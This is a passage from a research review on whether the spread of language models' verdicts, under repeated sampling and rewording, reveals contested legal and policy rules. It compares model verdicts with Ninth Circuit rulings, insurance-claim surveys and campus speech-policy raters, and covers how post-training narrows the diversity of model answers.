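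*Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) reports more hopeful results. Models spread their probability widely when judging whether "Students who study more tend to get better grades" is a causal claim, a question open to interpretation. A small model confidently misclassified the word "bug" in a software context. If ambiguity usually produced spread and ignorance usually produced confidence, entropy would be a good detector of ambiguity. But these are only a few examples, and semantic entropy has found errors on TriviaQA, which it could do only if ignorance often produced spread too.

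### Why text counts don't suit rules

Tomov and colleagues defend their use of text counts by arguing that a perfect model of its training text would reproduce the frequencies in that text. They also got similar distributions from three different collections of text. This shows that the counts are a stable measure of how often people write something, but the question for a rule is how defensible a reading is.

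How often an answer appears in text can differ a lot from how correct or well supported it is. In AmbigQA*, the answers to "What is the name of one princess in Frozen?" are Elsa, with 188 passages, and Anna, with 91. Both are equally correct, but people write about Elsa more. If one court bans electric scooters and a hundred websites report the decision, the count for "banned" rises by a hundred, but the argument for the opposite reading is no weaker unless the decision binds the reader.

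The answers in these sets also don't conflict. Heat and fuel are both components of the fire triangle, so someone who answers "heat" can also accept "fuel". The verdicts on the scooter do conflict, because it can't be both banned and allowed.

The biggest problem is new cases. To avoid bias, Tomov and colleagues dropped every question for which at least one correct answer had no passages. Applying the same step to rules would drop the cases nobody has written about, including the unforeseen ones that make open texture a problem.

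Labels from several people are a better source. *Structurally Separated Uncertainty in Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) uses text counts for MAQA* but takes the true distribution for restaurant reviews from annotators' labels. For rules, the annotators would have to be competent readers who know the rule and the facts.

### Variation within and between wordings

Even without human verdicts, a researcher can rule out some explanations by sampling several times under each of several wordings. Count "banned" as 1 and "allowed" as 0, and let pᵢ be the share of "banned" under wording i. The variance of all the verdicts then splits into a part within wordings and a part between them:

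p̄(1 − p̄) = (1/n) Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − p̄)²

Here n is the number of wordings and p̄ is the average share. The formula divides variance much as the mutual-information identity for readings divides entropy.

Suppose a model judges two cases under four wordings, ten times each:

| Case | "Banned" out of 10, by wording | Total variance | Within wordings | Between wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
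| Stable split | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Flip | 10, 0, 10, 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

These two cases are the stable middle and the jump from the paraphrase test, estimated here from repeated samples. Both have a pooled entropy of 1 bit, so only the division of the variance distinguishes them.

In real samples, chance alone can make the wordings appear to differ. A model with even odds of a ban under every wording might produce 4, 6, 7 and 3 bans in ten samples each, which puts 10% of the variance between wordings. With four wordings and ten samples each, the share due to chance averages 3/39, or about 8%, and exceeds 20% only about one time in twenty. With one sample per wording, all the variance counts as "between", so the method needs repeated samples of each wording.

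*Mapping from Meaning* (Cox, Xu and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to free-text answers by representing their meaning numerically. It gives the share expected between paraphrases by chance as roughly one divided by the number of samples per paraphrase. On trivia questions with two paraphrases and six samples each, that baseline was 17%. The measured share was 34% for the base version of Llama 2, a 2023 model, and 38% for the chat-tuned version. Wording therefore had a real effect, and tuning seems to have increased it.

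The share also depends on what a researcher measures. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), the choice of prompt accounted for 36% of the variance in how original the responses were but only 4% of the variance in how many ideas they contained. So a low share on one rule is not evidence that the share will be low on another.

Researchers disagree about what to call the two parts. Cox and colleagues call variation between wordings epistemic and variation within a wording aleatoric. Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, interpret variation between paraphrases as ambiguity in the question. In their own example, the model gave different answers to paraphrases of a question asking which Lloyd Webber musical premiered in the US on 10 December 1993. That question gives an exact date and isn't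 ambiguous, so the model probably didn't know the answer, which counts against their interpretation. On TriviaQA, their "input ambiguity" score also predicted Gemma 3 27B's wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.761, as a measure of ignorance would.

Cox and colleagues' label for the variation within a wording is also unreliable, since a model may guess at random under every wording. *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large Language Model Agents* concludes from a literature review that popular definitions of the two terms directly contradict each other. "Between wordings" and "within wordings" are clearer labels, and they leave the cause to be argued separately.

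That argument is necessary because a stable split doesn't prove contestation. A model with no information about sleeping bags could give even odds under all four wordings. The proof by Tomov and colleagues also applies here, since all four distributions come from the model and are compatible with any p*.

### Clear cases and second readers

Testing the model on clear cases provides information that rewording can't, because the researcher knows p* for them. Every competent reader agrees that the rule bans the delivery truck and allows the sleeping bag, so any spread in the model's verdicts on these must be error. If the model splits evenly on the scooter under every wording but its verdicts are unanimous on each of twenty clear cases, a general inability to apply the rule can't explain the split.

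The clear cases used as controls have to be difficult in the same ways as the doubtful one. An electric delivery van is a better control for the scooter than a sleeping bag, because a model that misinterprets how the rule applies to quiet electric motors would also give varying answers about the van. Even good controls cannot rule out that the model lacks a fact that matters only for scooters, such as how fast they go. Putting the relevant facts in the prompt makes this less likely.

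Only readers' verdicts bear directly on p*, but two readers per case can be enough to tell whether a set of cases is settled or contested. Suppose a model gives even odds on each of 100 cases. One reader per case will ban about 50 of them whether the cases are all settled, half as "banned" and half as "allowed", or all evenly contested. If a second, independent reader judges each case, the two readers will always agree on the settled cases but disagree about half the time on the contested ones.

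*The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (2026) expresses this as a formula. For all the cases to which a model gives the same score, let η be the overall share of bans and f* the true share of readers who would ban a given case:

η(1 − η) = E[f*(1 − f*)] + Var(f*)

The aleatoric part is the average of f*(1 − f*), which is half the rate at which two independent readers disagree. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) shows why the readers have to be independent. If the second label copies the first, we can estimate only the total uncertainty from the pair.

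The result holds for a group of cases, not for each one. A disagreement rate of 25% across 100 cases could mean that all of them are somewhat contested, or that half are evenly contested and half are settled. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) gives a similar guarantee, also averaged over the cases that receive the same prediction.

### Which conditions need judgment?

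*Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, October 2026) makes the fullest use so far of rewording and clear controls on real rules. It is about systems that check whether an AI agent has followed regulations. Such a system has to decide which conditions code can check and which need a judge. Code can check whether a firm kept its logs for 24 months, but not whether a disclosure was "adequate".

Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B each labelled 832 conditions as "decidable", meaning that a fixed procedure gives the answer without interpretation, or as "judgment". They ran at temperature 0, and Rhodes did not allow them to hedge. These are the shares of conditions on which the four models were not unanimous, first with a short definition of the labels and then with detailed instructions and examples:

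| Source of the conditions | Number | Short definition | Detailed instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 175 | 65% | 34% |
| FINRA, a US financial regulator | 56 | 52% | 32% |
| Rules for a credit agent | 73 | 33% | 33% |
| Synthetic rules | 328 | 23% | 11% |
| Clear controls | 120 | 0% | 0% |

The models judged whether each condition in the AI Act requires interpretation, not whether anyone had broken the Act in a particular case, so the 65% is not a rate of contested verdicts. A condition can require interpretation and still have an obvious answer most of the time. For example, a firm that discloses nothing has clearly not made an adequate disclosure.

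Rhodes then reworded the conditions in two ways. One used paraphrases that another model had written and checked, and the other put fixed, neutral phrases around the original text. The table gives the share of conditions on which a model contradicted its own label. The models had disagreed on the "disputed" conditions and been unanimous on the "clear" ones.

| Model | Paraphrases: disputed | Paraphrases: clear | Fixed phrases: disputed | Fixed phrases: clear |
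|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 28% | 6% | 33% | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 8% | 44% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet | 25% | 8% | 13% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16% | 10% | 20% | 27% |

When Rhodes repeated the original test months later, Opus gave the same label 99% of the time. Its verdicts hardly vary within one wording, so chance doesn't explain its result. The matched controls show that the effect is much larger on disputed conditions than on clear ones, at least for Opus and GPT-4o. With the fixed phrases, Sonnet shows almost no difference between the two, and Llama flipped more often on clear conditions, though that reversal could be chance because there were only 60 clear conditions.

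Flips are only moderately useful for finding disputed conditions. Flagging every condition on which Opus flipped under the fixed phrases would miss two thirds of the disputed ones. The figures imply an AUROC of 0.64 for Opus, 0.69 for GPT-4o and about 0.5 for the other two models.

### A defect in the models or a borderline in the rules?

Rhodes concludes that the disagreement is a "bug, not humility", because the results showed none of the patterns Rhodes would expect if the conditions were really ambiguous. In that case, the models would hedge, none would lean consistently in one direction, performance would suffer everywhere, and each model would at least be consistent with itself.

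The lack of hedging shows little about the model's confidence, because the instructions forbade hedging. At temperature 0, a model answers "decidable" whether it gives that label a probability of 51% or 99%, so its labels can look confident when it is nearly undecided.

If contestation causes the spread, models should agree on clear cases and disagree on borderline ones, as they did. Each model could also lean consistently one way. On regulatory text, GPT-4o labelled 74% of the decidable conditions as needing judgment, while Llama labelled 37% of the judgment conditions as decidable. Two lawyers with different ideas of what counts as "interpretation" could differ just as consistently, and each could defend their position.

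The flips are better evidence of a defect, since a neutral phrase shouldn't change a reader's settled view. But an irrelevant detail, like the order of options, changes a verdict most easily when the model is close to undecided, and that could explain why flips are concentrated on disputed conditions. Suppose each condition lies some distance from the line between the two labels, and rewording shifts it by a normally distributed random amount. A condition 0.44 standard deviations from the line will cross it 33% of the time, and one 1.64 standard deviations away will cross it 5% of the time. These are Opus's flip rates for disputed and other conditions, so the gap could arise even if rewording shifts both groups by the same amount on average, because the disputed conditions are closer to the line.

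On this view the nudges are a defect, as the 5% flip rate on clear conditions shows, but the flips still indicate which conditions are close calls for the model. Rhodes also chose the disputed conditions by whether models disagreed, which would tend to select close calls whether they were close because competent readers are divided or because the models lack some legal knowledge.

Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Sensitivity-Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models*, propose a criterion that could sharpen the test. They subtract a multiple of the model's entropy from its sensitivity to rewording and treat only the excess as a fault. A flip from 99% to 1% therefore counts as a fault, but a flip when each label has a probability of about 50% reflects appropriate uncertainty. Applying this to the conditions in Rhodes would require the label probabilities, which a single forced answer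 at temperature 0 doesn't provide.

The effect of the detailed instructions can also be interpreted in two ways. They made the models unanimous on 71 regulatory conditions that had been disputed, but the unanimous label matched the reference label only 57.7% of the time, compared with 88.8% when the models had agreed without the instructions. Eight different but equally correct examples settled a partly different set of conditions, and the resulting labels matched the reference 75.9% of the time. Rhodes calls this a lottery and takes it as further evidence against the models.

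But another language model supplied the reference labels for the regulatory text. If a condition is contested, its reference label is one defensible opinion among others, and we should expect a low match. Examples would then work like a drafter's stipulation, settling a meaning that the words had left open, and different examples would settle it differently. The low match is evidence of error only if the conditions have correct labels, which is the point in dispute.

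The strongest evidence of a defect comes from conditions on which the models agreed. One of the credit agent's rules forbids it to set the field "customer_consent_logged" to true without explicit consent. The agent writes this field itself, so reading it shows only what the agent recorded, even though the field's name makes the condition look like a simple lookup. All four models leaned towards "decidable" on the agent's rules, and 17% of the conditions they unanimously labelled "decidable" needed judgment. A divergence score would be 0 for all of those conditions.

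Repeated sampling didn't expose such errors either. Rhodes had a model extract the facts for 20 conditions five times each, at temperature 1, and found that the consistency of its extractions did not distinguish decidable conditions from those requiring judgment. The AUROC was between 0.42 and 0.48, though with 13 conditions of one kind and 7 of the other, these estimates could easily be off by 0.2.

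Rhodes concedes that some disputed conditions are "genuinely grey" and that reasonable annotators would split on them. A single model's confident label is still a poor guide, whether the condition has no right label or the model has missed it. It is still unknown how many conditions are grey. The models disagreed on 34% of 53 FINRA rules, but only one person sorted those rules by hand, so the labels can't show where people disagree. A second annotator sorting the same rules independently would give the first estimate of how many are grey.

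## Comparing divergence with courts and human readers

Human verdicts are the only direct evidence that a rule is contested, and several researchers have compared them with a model's verdicts. They took the human verdicts from courts, surveys of ordinary readers, and people who applied a policy to real incidents. These sources measure different things, so how useful a model looks can depend on which one it is compared with.

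### What each standard measures

A court's finding of ambiguity is a legal conclusion. In US law a text is ambiguous if it can reasonably have more than one meaning, but judges usually decide this after reading the surrounding provisions and earlier cases, so a phrase that looks doubtful on its own may turn out to be clear. Textualist judges consult legislative history only when a text is ambiguous, and a court that finds a regulation ambiguous may defer to the agency's reading of it. Judges can therefore have reasons other than the wording to find ambiguity or avoid finding it. They also have no agreed threshold for how unclear a text must be. Scher quotes Justice Elena Kagan's observation that some people think a text is clear where others still see "a lot of question marks".

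A split among judges is closer to the definition of contestation, because each judge is a competent reader who knows the rule and the facts. But a federal appeals panel normally has only three members. If competent readers would divide 80–20 on a question, three independent judges would still agree 52% of the time, and they would agree 25% of the time even if readers were evenly divided. Unanimity is therefore weak evidence that a case is settled, although a split is good evidence that it is contested.

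A survey reaches many more readers, so it can estimate the share who would give each verdict. It suits texts that courts read by their ordinary meaning, such as insurance policies, better than it suits technical statutes. Scher notes that respondents may not represent the population and may favour the first option listed. With thirty respondents per case, each estimated share also has a standard error of up to 9 percentage points.

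Researchers can also ask people to apply a policy to particular incidents, which is the task a detector has to predict. Some of the resulting disagreement will come from carelessness, but probably not all of it. Dong and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski in which people judged whether one sentence followed from another. For many pairs, disagreement persisted as the researchers collected more judgments and gave people more context.

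### Eight appeals in the Ninth Circuit

Scher compared GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023, with the Ninth Circuit on eight cases from 2023 and 2024. The appeal in each case depended on a disputed text, and the court said explicitly whether that text was ambiguous. Three of the texts were statutes, two were regulations, two were contracts and one was a treaty.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 100 paraphrases of a question about each text. For each paraphrase, Scher calculated GPT-4 Turbo's probability-weighted confidence, from 0 for "no" to 100 for "yes", and averaged the results for each text. Scher inferred ambiguity from this average and never asked the model whether a text was ambiguous. Scher counted the three texts with averages of 32, 43 and 66 as ambiguous. In the other five cases, the model was nearly certain of its answer.

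| | Court's majority: ambiguous | Court's majority: not ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| Model: ambiguous | 1 (*Buero*) | 2 (*Leuthauser*, *Toledo*) |
| Model: not ambiguous | 2 (*M&T Farms*, *Trumbull*) | 3 (*Gonzales*, *Paulson*, *Scheu*) |

Scher's results section reports five matches, but the case-by-case table in the same article shows four. The model signalled ambiguity in one of the three cases where the majority found it, and in two of the five where the majority did not. Ranking the cases by how close their averages are to 50 doesn't help. The resulting AUROC is between 0.40 and 0.47, depending on where *Paulson* ranks, since Scher reports no exact average for it.

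The model did no better at predicting splits among judges. Scher's table lists divisions in *Gonzales*, *Paulson* and *Trumbull*, and the model was confident in all three. The model signaled ambiguity in three other cases, where the table lists no disagreement. Three signals placed at random would miss all the divided cases about 18% of the time.

Eight cases can't prove much in either direction. Coin tosses would also average four matches, but a standard 95% interval for the true rate of agreement runs from 16% to 84%. A detector that agreed with the court 70% of the time would match it in four or fewer of eight cases about one time in five. The set also has no proper controls, because every case was doubtful enough for someone to appeal. In *Scheu*, the closest to a clear case, the question was whether a man had "abducted" a woman when he dragged her at least 35 feet into a cornfield before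 assaulting her, and the model's average was 99.

### Matches and mismatches up close

*Buero* is the only ambiguous text that the model flagged. Amazon workers in Oregon wanted pay for the time they spent in security screening, and state law counts "time of authorized attendance" as work time. The court thought the phrase could mean any time an employee may be on the premises, or only time spent waiting for an assignment. The model's answers clustered around 0, 50 and 100, so much of their spread came from jumps between extremes, although their average of 66 looks like a similar doubt. Scher concludes that the model reached the right label for unreliable reasons.

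*Generative Gap Filling* (2026) criticises a similar study by Choi for reporting how widely answers spread but not how often the verdict flips. In *Buero* the verdict did flip, since some answers were near 0 and others near 100. Scher adds that people would have given a bell curve of moderate answers, but no survey supports this, and people who are sure of opposite verdicts would also give answers at the extremes. Comparing the paraphrases would be more informative. If those that produced "yes" leaned towards one of the court's two meanings and those that produced "no" leaned towards the other, the flips would reflect a real ambiguity in the statute.

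*Leuthauser* was a false alarm by the court's standard. The question was whether airport security officers are law enforcement officers under a statute covering anyone with the power to "execute searches, seize evidence, or make arrests". The court held that any one of these powers is plainly enough, and screening passengers is a search. The model's answers ranged from 0 to 100 but were mostly near 0. Scher suggests that it read the "or" as "and" and required all three powers. This is a guess, since the data contain only numbers, but misreading the list would produce this kind of spread even if the statute's meaning were not contested.

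In *M&T Farms*, a partnership sold its partners' crops, and the dispute was whether selling counts as "farming activity" under a federal insurance policy. The court found the term ambiguous and deferred to the federal insurer, which said that it does. The model's answer was also yes, with an average confidence of 98. That answer matched the court's result, but the confidence score gave no sign that the term was open to dispute. It would not have warned a lawyer who followed *Generative Gap Filling*, which argues that lawyers can tell when to be sceptical of a model because its uncertainty can be measured.

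Some of the other results reflect how the comparison was set up more than how the model performed. In *Trumbull*, the majority called "large capacity magazine" ambiguous because "large" is a matter of degree, while a concurring judge called the term merely vague. Scher instead asked whether a pistol loaded with 17 rounds qualified, and the model answered 100 every time. A term can be open-textured and still apply clearly to the case at hand, as "vehicle" does to a delivery truck. In *Toledo*, Scher asked about the words "charged with" in isolation, but the court had also read the rest of the treaty and similar treaties, so the model's doubt about the phrase alone may have been reasonable.

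*Paulson* counts as a match because the court's majority and the model both treated a tax statute as clear, but they read it in opposite ways. The model was nearly certain that the phrase "on the date of the decedent's death" applied to two verbs, while the majority held that it applied to only one. When two readers are each sure of opposite answers, the text is probably contested.

### Insurance claims and ordinary readers

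Purushothama, Min and colleagues used a much larger set of human answers as their standard in *Prompting from the bench* (first circulated as *Not ready for the bench*). They took 138 insurance claims from an earlier survey of more than 1,300 native English speakers in the US. In one claim, a policy covers a car and its "accessories", and an accident damages the navigation system inside. About 30 people per claim had been asked whether the policy covered the loss, and they answered "yes", "no" or "can't decide".

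The researchers put each claim to 15 models, worded in nine ways. They asked for "yes or no" or "no or yes", negated the question, asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement, and offered options A and B in either order. The models were GPT-4 and 14 open models, none larger than 70 billion parameters. Most had little training beyond predicting text, because the researchers wanted to test the argument that training on a vast amount of text makes a model a good guide to ordinary usage. The results are therefore a poor guide to current models.

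Three models gave the same answer to all 138 claims when asked the plain yes-or-no question. Across the nine forms of the question, a model's verdict stayed the same in only 9 of 2,070 combinations of model and claim. GPT-4's verdict changed at least once on 133 claims (96%), so a change of verdict alone could not have picked out the contested ones. On 120 of those 133, though, it gave the same verdict in seven or eight forms. Four of the forms produced two thirds of the minority verdicts. Three of those four contained "disagree" or a negation, and a question like "Do you disagree that John is not covered?" is hard for people too.

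The researchers then compared the models' probabilities with the share of people who said the claim was covered. They measured the fit by R², the proportion of the variation in the human shares that a straight-line fit to the model's probabilities explains. With the plain question, R² was 0.60 for GPT-4 and 0.52 for the largest tuned Llama model. No other model exceeded 0.27 with any form of the question. With the best possible cut-off, GPT-4's probabilities predicted the majority's verdict 83% of the time, against 61% for always answering "covered".

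These figures measure how well a model predicts which way people lean, which it can do without detecting disagreement. Suppose people unanimously accept 40 of 100 claims, unanimously reject 40 and divide evenly on the other 20. A model that gives every claim a probability of 0 or 1, is right on the clear claims and guesses on the rest would score an R² of 0.80. Its entropy would be 0 for every claim, so entropy couldn't identify the 20 contested ones.

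GPT-4 also somewhat overestimated how far people would agree. The fitted line implies that, on average, about 82% of people said a claim was covered when GPT-4 was certain that it was, and about 30% still said so when GPT-4 was certain that it was not. An older model, InstructGPT, had also overestimated agreement on these claims, though a few worked examples in the prompt reduced the error.

GPT-4 could also be confidently wrong where people mostly agreed. In one example, a sculptor fills a bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and the paint damages the walls. The policy covers damage from "a sudden, unforeseen flow of water from an internal source". Only 17% of people thought this claim was covered, but GPT-4 strongly favoured coverage. The question in the prompt was about the meaning of "internal source", which may have led GPT-4 to give too little weight to the fact that paint isn't water.

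*Prompting from the bench* also describes later work. Petersen and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 on similar claims and found that, with reasoning switched on, its verdicts changed much less between forms of the question but still didn't match people's. That should reduce false alarms, but it doesn't show that the model is uncertain about the right cases. Martínez (2025) used terms from decided US cases and found that GPT-4 agreed with most laypeople on 78% of them, and on 83% of those where laypeople had a clear majority. Judges, lawyers and laypeople also differed from each other, so a detector that matched one group perfectly would still miss some disagreements within another.

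Terms such as "reasonable" invite even more disagreement. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared models with people on 25 legal questions about what is reasonable. The models' answers tended to be near the middle of people's answers and varied less, but on 19 questions they tended to be significantly higher or lower. Most of these differences were moderate, but on a question about the detention of immigrants, a model's answer was higher than a person's in 94% of pairings. Models' answers can vary too little and still be useful for ranking cases, provided they vary more where people disagree more.

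### Disagreement over a policy's consequences

Dong and colleagues tested that more directly in October 2026. They define ambiguity as the amount of disagreement that arises when people with different outlooks decide whether a text allows particular actions. A text can sound precise and still be highly ambiguous by this measure. One of their examples requires all new commercial developments to achieve "net-zero carbon emissions from the date of completion". A property developer might count trees planted abroad towards the target, while an environmental campaigner might refuse to.

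Their score, DELTA, starts with two questions to each rater, whether the policy permits a case and whether it prohibits it. Let q be 1 if the rater says that it permits the case and 0 otherwise, and let q′ be 1 if the rater says that it prohibits the case and 0 otherwise. The rater's judgment is

x = (q + 1 − q′) / 2

and the disagreement about the case is

d = 4x̄(1 − x̄)

where x̄ is the average judgment of all the raters. Two verdicts drawn at random conflict with probability 2x̄(1 − x̄), which is at most one half, so doubling it gives a scale from 0 to 1. If 18 of 30 raters say that the park rule permits the scooter and 12 say that it prohibits it, x̄ is 0.6 and d is 0.96. The DELTA score of a policy is the average of d over all the cases.

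A rater who answers no to both questions gets a judgment of 0.5. Dong and colleagues give the example of a school policy against using AI for homework and a student who uses AI to quiz herself, which the policy neither prohibits nor expressly permits. If every rater answers no to both questions, d is 1, the maximum, even though they all agree. Dong and colleagues accept this result because a policy that settles nothing has also failed to determine what people may do. But these raters aren't contesting what the policy means. The formula can separate doubt within raters from differences between them, and only the differences show that readers reach opposite verdicts.

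Collecting human judgments for every draft would be slow, so the researchers simulated them. GPT-5 receives two policies on the same topic and writes scenarios that comply with one but violate the other, to target the points where the policies differ. It also invents 30 stakeholders, in pairs with opposing interests, and writes a short biography of each. Gemini 2.5 Flash then answers both questions as each stakeholder would, at temperature 1. The researchers switched off its reasoning because it tended to collapse the spread of answers.

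These stakeholders form a panel like the twelve legal strategies that He and colleagues used, but its members differ in outlook rather than method. The simulation has some oddities. GPT-5's stakeholders for a British debate about the prison population included a 67-year-old homeowner in Michigan whose car had been stolen from her driveway.

### How well the simulation matched people

To check the score, Dong and colleagues wrote 20 university speech policies, ranging from "The university affirms its commitment to truth" to a close paraphrase of the legal test for incitement. US adults, split evenly between Republicans, Democrats and independents, judged whether each policy permitted and prohibited each of 20 real campus controversies, with 30 people per policy. The researchers told them to put aside their own views and act like a referee.

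The simulated and human scores had a rank correlation of 0.48, where 1 would mean that both put the policies in the same order and 0 that the orders were unrelated. With only 20 policies, a standard 95% interval runs from about 0.05 to 0.76. The simulation's rankings were stable even with only 10 cases and 10 simulated raters, correlating at 0.87 with its rankings from the full set. More simulated raters would therefore do little to bring its rankings closer to the human ones.

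In the check, people and simulated raters judged the same real controversies, so it didn't test whether the scenarios GPT-5 invents divide people. It also compared only averages over 20 cases. People and simulated raters could be split over different incidents and still produce the same average for a policy, but a system that refers difficult cases to a person has to identify the specific incidents.

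Dong and colleagues also compared DELTA with simpler measures. They had GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro rate each policy's ambiguity from 1 to 7 and averaged the ratings. The averages correlated only weakly with the human scores. A second prompt, which explained the idea of consequences and told the models to imagine difficult scenarios first, also did much worse than DELTA. A measure of how concrete each policy's wording was had almost no relationship with human disagreement. Verdicts on cases evidently provided information that was missing from a general impression of the text.

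The adversarial test, in which the direct ratings were nearly reversed, is weaker support. For it, Dong and colleagues wrote policies about the 1999 Australian referendum on becoming a republic, including vague-sounding ones that two groups would apply alike and precise-sounding ones that would divide them. They also wrote the descriptions of both groups that the simulated raters followed. DELTA scored the ten policies designed for agreement below the ten designed for conflict, which mainly shows that Gemini followed those descriptions.

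Direct ratings can work when tailored to a domain. Dong and colleagues cite Hall and Paschal (2026), who had a model use a hand-built checklist to score the clarity of prediction-market contracts, which are bets on future events. The scores predicted which contracts were later disputed, with an AUROC of about 0.75. Real disputes are a demanding standard because the people who disagree have money at stake.

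Dong and colleagues also used DELTA to test whether vague proposals win support from opposing camps. In four public consultations, one in Taiwan and three in Austria, more ambiguous statements did not attract broader support. However, they had no human DELTA scores for these statements, so inaccurate simulated scores could also explain the result.

### Discretion under broad principles

AI developers also use principles much broader than campus policies. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, studied when such principles leave a choice open, and how people and models then choose. They used two public datasets, one from Anthropic and the other PKU-SafeRLHF, in which human annotators had picked the better of two chatbot responses. For each of 21 principles, such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty", they had GPT-4o decide which response the principle favoured,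 if either.

If at least one principle favours a response and none favours the other, the principles determine the choice. If two principles favour different responses, whoever chooses has to use discretion. For example, one principle may favour "Take an aspirin" because it is more helpful, while another favours "See a doctor" because it refers the user to an expert. Principles conflicted on 15–20% of the response pairs.

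The table shows how often annotators and models chose against the principles when the principles agreed. For cases where principles conflicted, Buyl and colleagues ranked them by how often each prevailed and compared the models' rankings with the human one. A distance of 0% between two rankings means they have the same order, and 100% means the order is reversed.

| | Against agreed principles: Anthropic | Against agreed principles: PKU | Distance from human ranking: Anthropic | Distance from human ranking: PKU |
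|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 28.9% | 14.4% | – | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 6.9% | 36.6% | 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6% | 7.7% | 52.8% | 16.1% |
| GPT-4o | 0.7% | 0.9% | 35.1% | 25.1% |

GPT-4o's low rates in the left-hand columns mean little, because GPT-4o also judged what the principles favoured. Buyl and colleagues call the human departures arbitrary, which seems too harsh. The 21 principles came from a separate project, so the annotators weren't trying to follow them and may have had good reasons that aren't on the list. GPT-4o may also have misapplied some principles.

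Two random rankings would be 50% apart on average, so DeepSeek-V3's priorities had no visible relation to the annotators' on the Anthropic data. People had also labelled the PKU pairs separately for helpfulness and for safety, and the rankings from these labels were 26% and 32% away from the ranking based on their overall preference. All three models came closer than either, so the PKU result is better than it looks.

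So these models often resolved conflicts using different priorities from people's, at least on the Anthropic data. The study can't show whether the models and people were uncertain about the same pairs, because it treats all the human labels in a dataset as the work of one annotator. Several independent labels for each pair would show which conflicts divide people.

### Where the comparisons support the hypothesis

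The best evidence that simulated disagreement rises with human disagreement comes from 20 short institutional speech policies that members of the public applied to concrete incidents. The relationship was only moderate, and it held only for each policy's average. The policies also varied widely, from a slogan to a legal test. A drafter usually has to choose between two similar versions of one rule, which are harder to tell apart.

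For terms in insurance policies, the evidence supports the claim that a good model's verdict leans the same way as most people's. It doesn't yet show that the model is least certain where people are most divided. For statutes and other texts before an appeals court, the comparison supports neither claim, but it involved one old model, eight cases, and prompts that often left out the context the judges relied on. For broad principles, nobody has compared the models' uncertainty with human disagreement.

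Researchers could run some of the missing tests with existing human data. The campus study collected human verdicts on 400 combinations of policy and case, and the insurance survey collected them on 138 claims. Researchers could sample a current model repeatedly on each one and check whether its entropy is higher when people are more evenly divided. That would test the hypothesis case by case, which is how a detector has to work.

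## When the samples agree on a contested case

Suppose a model judges the electric scooter ten times and answers "banned" every time, although competent readers disagree. The entropy of its verdicts is 0. If paraphrases, listed readings and interpretive strategies don't change the verdict, and every other model on a panel agrees, then every divergence score is 0, just as it is for the delivery truck.

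Some of these misses occur by chance because the sample is small. Ten identical verdicts are consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a model that would give a different verdict up to 26% of the time. A hundred identical verdicts lower that limit to 3%.

A low temperature can also make the samples agree. A model that splits 80–20 at temperature 1 gives the minority verdict only 0.4% of the time at temperature 0.25, so ten runs all agree 96% of the time. The experimenter can fix both problems by drawing more samples at temperature 1. If the verdicts still agree, the model puts almost all its probability on one answer because of how it was trained.

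### How training narrows a model's answers

Developers first train a model to predict text. They then train it to be a useful assistant, using examples of good answers and judgments about which of two answers is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, one of the main methods, rewards the model for answers that people prefer and penalises it for moving far from the original model. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, give the formula for the best solution to this trade-off:

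π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) exp(β r(x, y))

Here π₀(y | x) is the probability that the original model gives answer y to question x, r is the reward, and β sets how strongly training favours reward over staying close to the original model. If "banned" earns Δ more reward than "allowed", training multiplies the odds of "banned" by exp(βΔ).

Suppose the original model answers "banned" half the time for the scooter, and 55% of annotators prefer that answer. The standard way of turning preferences into rewards gives Δ = ln(55/45), or about 0.2. With β = 20, the odds of "banned" rise from 1:1 to 55:1. The model now answers "banned" 98% of the time, even though only 55% of annotators preferred it, and ten runs will all agree about 84% of the time.

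Dierking and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 on everyday decisions with two reasonable options, one for each end of a cultural value such as individualism versus collectivism. When the training answers always favoured one end, the models soon chose that end on nearly all new questions, even those about work and family, which the training had left out. Commercial models are trained for a mixture of aims, so the effect on them may be smaller.

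Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured the loss in Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released a version from every stage of training. They drew 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives changes as a percentage of the original model's diversity:

| Version | Training on example answers | Training on preferences | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
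|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons first) | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | – | 93% |

Preference training is therefore only part of the cause. The Think version lost most of its diversity earlier, during training on examples from just two other models. Making it answer without reasoning didn't restore it.

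The Think version's losses were largest on conversations about contested values (78%) and questions about common misconceptions (79%). The conversations are the closest of these tasks to contested rules, but answers can become more alike in general meaning and still take different sides. In a separate test, the Think version's answers to the value questions still contradicted each other on balance, while the Instruct version's no longer did. Karouzos and colleagues couldn't tell whether the contradictions reflected different stances or just incoherence.

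Some of the loss of variety is also desirable, because some of the original answers were wrong. Removing wrong answers explains more than 90% of the loss on one programming test but only about 17% on a test of following instructions. Nobody can make the same calculation for contested rules, which have no agreed answers.

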